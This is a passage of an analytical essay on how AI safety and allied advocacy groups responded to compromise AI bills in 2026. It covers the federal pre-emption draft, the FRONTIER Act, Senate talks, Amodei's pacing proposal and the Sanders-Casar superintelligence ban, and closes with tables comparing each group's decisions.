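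Many signatories, including unions, consumer organisations and an environmental group, the Center for Biological Diversity, had different priorities from AI safety groups. Demand Progress's adviser, Colin McGlynn, complained about chatbots that flirt with children, pornographic deepfakes and automated decisions about jobs and health. People mainly worried about such harms would gain little from a bill on catastrophic risk and would lose state laws they care about. They are valuable allies against pre-emption, but a safety group can't count on them to fight for six-monthly audits.

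Public Citizen also signed. It had rejected the tobacco settlement in 1997 and the Waxman-Markey climate bill in 2009, so this was the third large federal compromise it had rejected, each on an unrelated subject. Some theories would predict that a group like Public Citizen, which has paid staff and works on many issues, would be the most willing to settle. The AFL-CIO took a similar position, though it was not hostile to federal rules. Its president, Liz Shuler, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the federation would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but would not accept limits on what states could do to protect workers.

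All of these groups had fairly little to lose by refusing. California's law was already in force and would stay so if the draft failed, much as New York's pause on fracking would have continued if any deal had collapsed. The groups also had allies in Congress. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft could not serve as "the basis for productive dialogue". It also lists the draft's supporters, who included two technology trade associations and four other House members, two from each party.

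### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan then split up their package. When they introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act in July, ARI called the new bill an improvement and asked for changes to its pre-emption language. ARI thus moved from refusal to conditional support within two months. Its staff, legal form and leadership had not changed, so the shift must have come from the terms of the offer or from ARI's view of its chances.

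By mid-September the bill had not had a hearing, and Obernolte hoped for one in November. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, believed large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits, and that this part of the debate could move quickly. Such agreement makes a law easier to pass, but it may also mean that the law requires little that companies would object to.

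Senators were negotiating separately. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described their bill in September as the most likely route to a law that year, but said the senators disagreed about how far it should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made her concerns public on September 9. The talks had not produced a law by the election. It is hard to say what safety groups conceded in them, because groups usually make such concessions to senators and their staff in private.

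The midterm elections then changed what Trahan could offer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state AI laws that were less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

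This would turn the federal law into a floor, which is roughly what ARI had asked for. The groups that refused in June got a better offer by waiting, but mostly because Democrats won a large House majority and Trahan no longer needed Republican votes there. If Republicans had kept the House, the same refusals might have ended with no federal law at all. Trahan's formula could lead to disputes over which laws are stricter. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits.

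### Pacing, pausing and banning

The bargain closest to PauseAI's demand concerns the speed of AI development. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In November Amodei outlined legislation that went further, but he still rejected a pause.

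Sanders and Casar announced a very different proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3 and introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would decide |
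|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing, September and November 2026 | Unsafe models, and possibly the use of powerful new models to build their successors | 60 to 90 days for the possible waiting period | Companies at first; the government, if Congress passed his proposals |
| The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill | Training and modification of systems above a threshold of computing power | Until a new federal department is fully staffed and has safety rules in place | The new department |
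| The ban in the Sanders-Casar bill | Development and release of superintelligence | Permanently | Congress, which would have to repeal the law |

Under the bill, companies would have to send the new department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty".

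The sponsors' summaries define superintelligence differently. The one-page summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a ban using the first definition could apply to a product already on sale, while one using the second might not. Activists who want to know whether the bill meets their demand to ban superintelligence would have to read its legal text closely.

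Even this bill offers some pause groups less than they ask for. PauseAI wants training to stop until binding international standards exist, but the bill's pause would end when one country's new department had its rules ready. PauseAI US wants a treaty, and the bill would only require the government to seek one. But the Future of Life Institute wants a ban that could end if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it, so a permanent ban goes beyond its demand. ControlAI's demand is probably the closest to the bill.

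Some employees of AI companies supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". We would not expect this if people followed whoever pays them. These employees took a harder line in public than some people who work for safety groups.

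Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse their ban and called for "a more measured approach". The Alliance had criticised the June draft for protecting too little, but this bill went further than it wanted. Both responses came from the same organisation within four months, so differences in structure can't explain them. They fit the Alliance's position, since it wants strong federal safeguards and has never demanded a permanent ban.

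A simpler explanation may be that Steinhauser might have lost readers and contacts on the right by endorsing a bill from two leading progressives. He used to work as a Republican campaign strategist, and three weeks earlier he had written in the conservative *Washington Examiner* to urge Trump to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping. The Alliance's answer would have been a better test of its views on a ban if a Republican had introduced the same text.

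### Have pause groups accepted pacing?

There is no good evidence that PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Future of Life Institute has replaced its demand for a halt with pacing. There is also little evidence of formal refusals. The closest is Westover and Sheffield's warning about safety-washing, but they are forecasters who don't run a pause campaign.

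A pause group would find it hard to reject "pacing" outright because the term can mean any speed. The group could endorse pacing as the direction it wants and keep asking for a full stop. But if it then joined talks about how long the waiting period should be, it would be bargaining over 60 or 90 days instead of its original demand. PauseAI's chief executive had already told marchers in February that they all agreed on slowing down. A politician could quote that back to him to argue for a short delay.

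Other advocates ask only for pacing, so they concede nothing by supporting it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the race should at minimum slow down while models are around human level. He thinks companies need that time to test their models and get better at controlling them, and that without it a disaster is more likely than not. Amodei uses similar language, but Wiblin wants the slowdown to last as long as that work takes, which may be much more than 90 days.

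### Requests to the new Congress

The Congress elected in November 2026 is much more favourable to AI regulation than the last one, but a pause would still face a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

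In the earlier worked example, a group that accepted a compromise got something at once. But a president who dislikes all binding AI rules may veto the compromise too, so accepting it may bring nothing. Wiblin expects measures that both parties support to be the easiest to pass, such as stopping China from stealing AI models and restricting chip exports. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches. He also suggests adding money for AI oversight to budget and defence bills, which a president finds hard to veto, and making company staff testify under oath. He acknowledges that none of this would slow AI development by much.

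The clearest published requests to the new Congress come from groups that do not ask for a pause in training. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, that calls for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to block the release of catastrophically risky models. The Tech Oversight Project wants hearings with chief executives and new laws on social media, AI and data centres. Both groups ask for more than SB 53 provides.

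Before the election, Sanders and Casar said their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, and they described it as a starting point. Common Dreams reports that a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the pause and the ban. This gives pause groups a good reason to hold out for the bill, but people who support a ban may still vote on other issues, such as food prices. Accounts of the election also differ on how much AI mattered. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, while Wiblin ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing to the Democrats.

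Wiblin thinks a pause or ban will become possible only after another shocking incident. He expects informed groups to unite then behind the slogan "ban superintelligence", and he urges people to draft good legislation now. His prediction resembles Goldstone's finding that protest groups tended to succeed during national crises. It gives a pause group a reason to keep its demand in public view even if the demand has no chance this year. A group that had switched to pacing could switch back after an incident, but voters and legislators would have less reason to think of that group first.

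### What firmness seems to follow

Volunteer structure can't explain the decisions in these bargains, because organisations with paid staff made nearly all of the recorded ones. Encode and ARI are both professionalised, yet Encode supported a disclosure law in California while ARI refused a federal draft that contained audits. No AI safety group is known to have put a legislator's offer to a vote of its members, so the hypothesis that member control makes groups firmer has not really been tested. PauseAI US's apparent support for SB 1047 is weak evidence against the idea that a group with many volunteers will refuse anything short of its full demand.

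Funding so far explains little about how safety groups respond when offered less than they asked for, partly because donors rarely say publicly what they think of a particular bill. The AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill went against their employers' apparent interests, and there is no documented case of a safety group changing its answer after a funder objected. Pressure from funders would usually leave no public trace, though, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

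Of the possible explanations, a group's original demand best fits what it decided. Encode wanted legal safeguards that included transparency, and it accepted a transparency law. ARI wanted federal rules that went beyond disclosure and left states free to regulate, so it refused the June draft and then bargained over the FRONTIER Act. The Alliance for Secure AI had not asked for a ban and did not endorse one. This explanation is partly circular, though, because observers often infer what a group wants from the bills it supports. The terms of the offer and the consequences of refusing it also matter. Every AI safety group known to have answered the June draft objected to pre-emption, and each could do so knowing that existing state laws would survive if the bill failed.

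There are also far fewer separate cases here than bills. SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047 and two of the same sponsors, New York's final law borrowed heavily from SB 53, and the federal draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. There are about three distinct bargains: one over how strict state laws should be, one over whether federal law should replace them, and one over the pace of development. The groups that want a halt have not yet given a clear answer in the third, which matters most for a pause.

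| Group | Measure | Decision | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | Kept supporting it | Vetoed |
| PauseAI US | SB 1047 | Appears to have supported it as a first step | Vetoed |
| Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | SB 53 | Supported it as a first step | Law since 2025 |
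| ParentsTogether Action, Tech Oversight Project | Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act | Refused | Law, with most of the changes |
| ARI | June 2026 federal draft | Refused | Split into separate bills |
| Alliance for Secure AI | June 2026 federal draft | Praised parts, opposed pre-emption | Split into separate bills |
| LawAI | June 2026 federal draft | Sought narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers | Split into separate bills |
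| Demand Progress and more than 130 others | June 2026 federal draft | Refused | Split into separate bills |
| ARI | FRONTIER Act | Sought changes | Trahan rewriting it |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Praised the sponsors, did not endorse the ban | In committee |
| PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Future of Life Institute | Pacing | No clear answer | No law |
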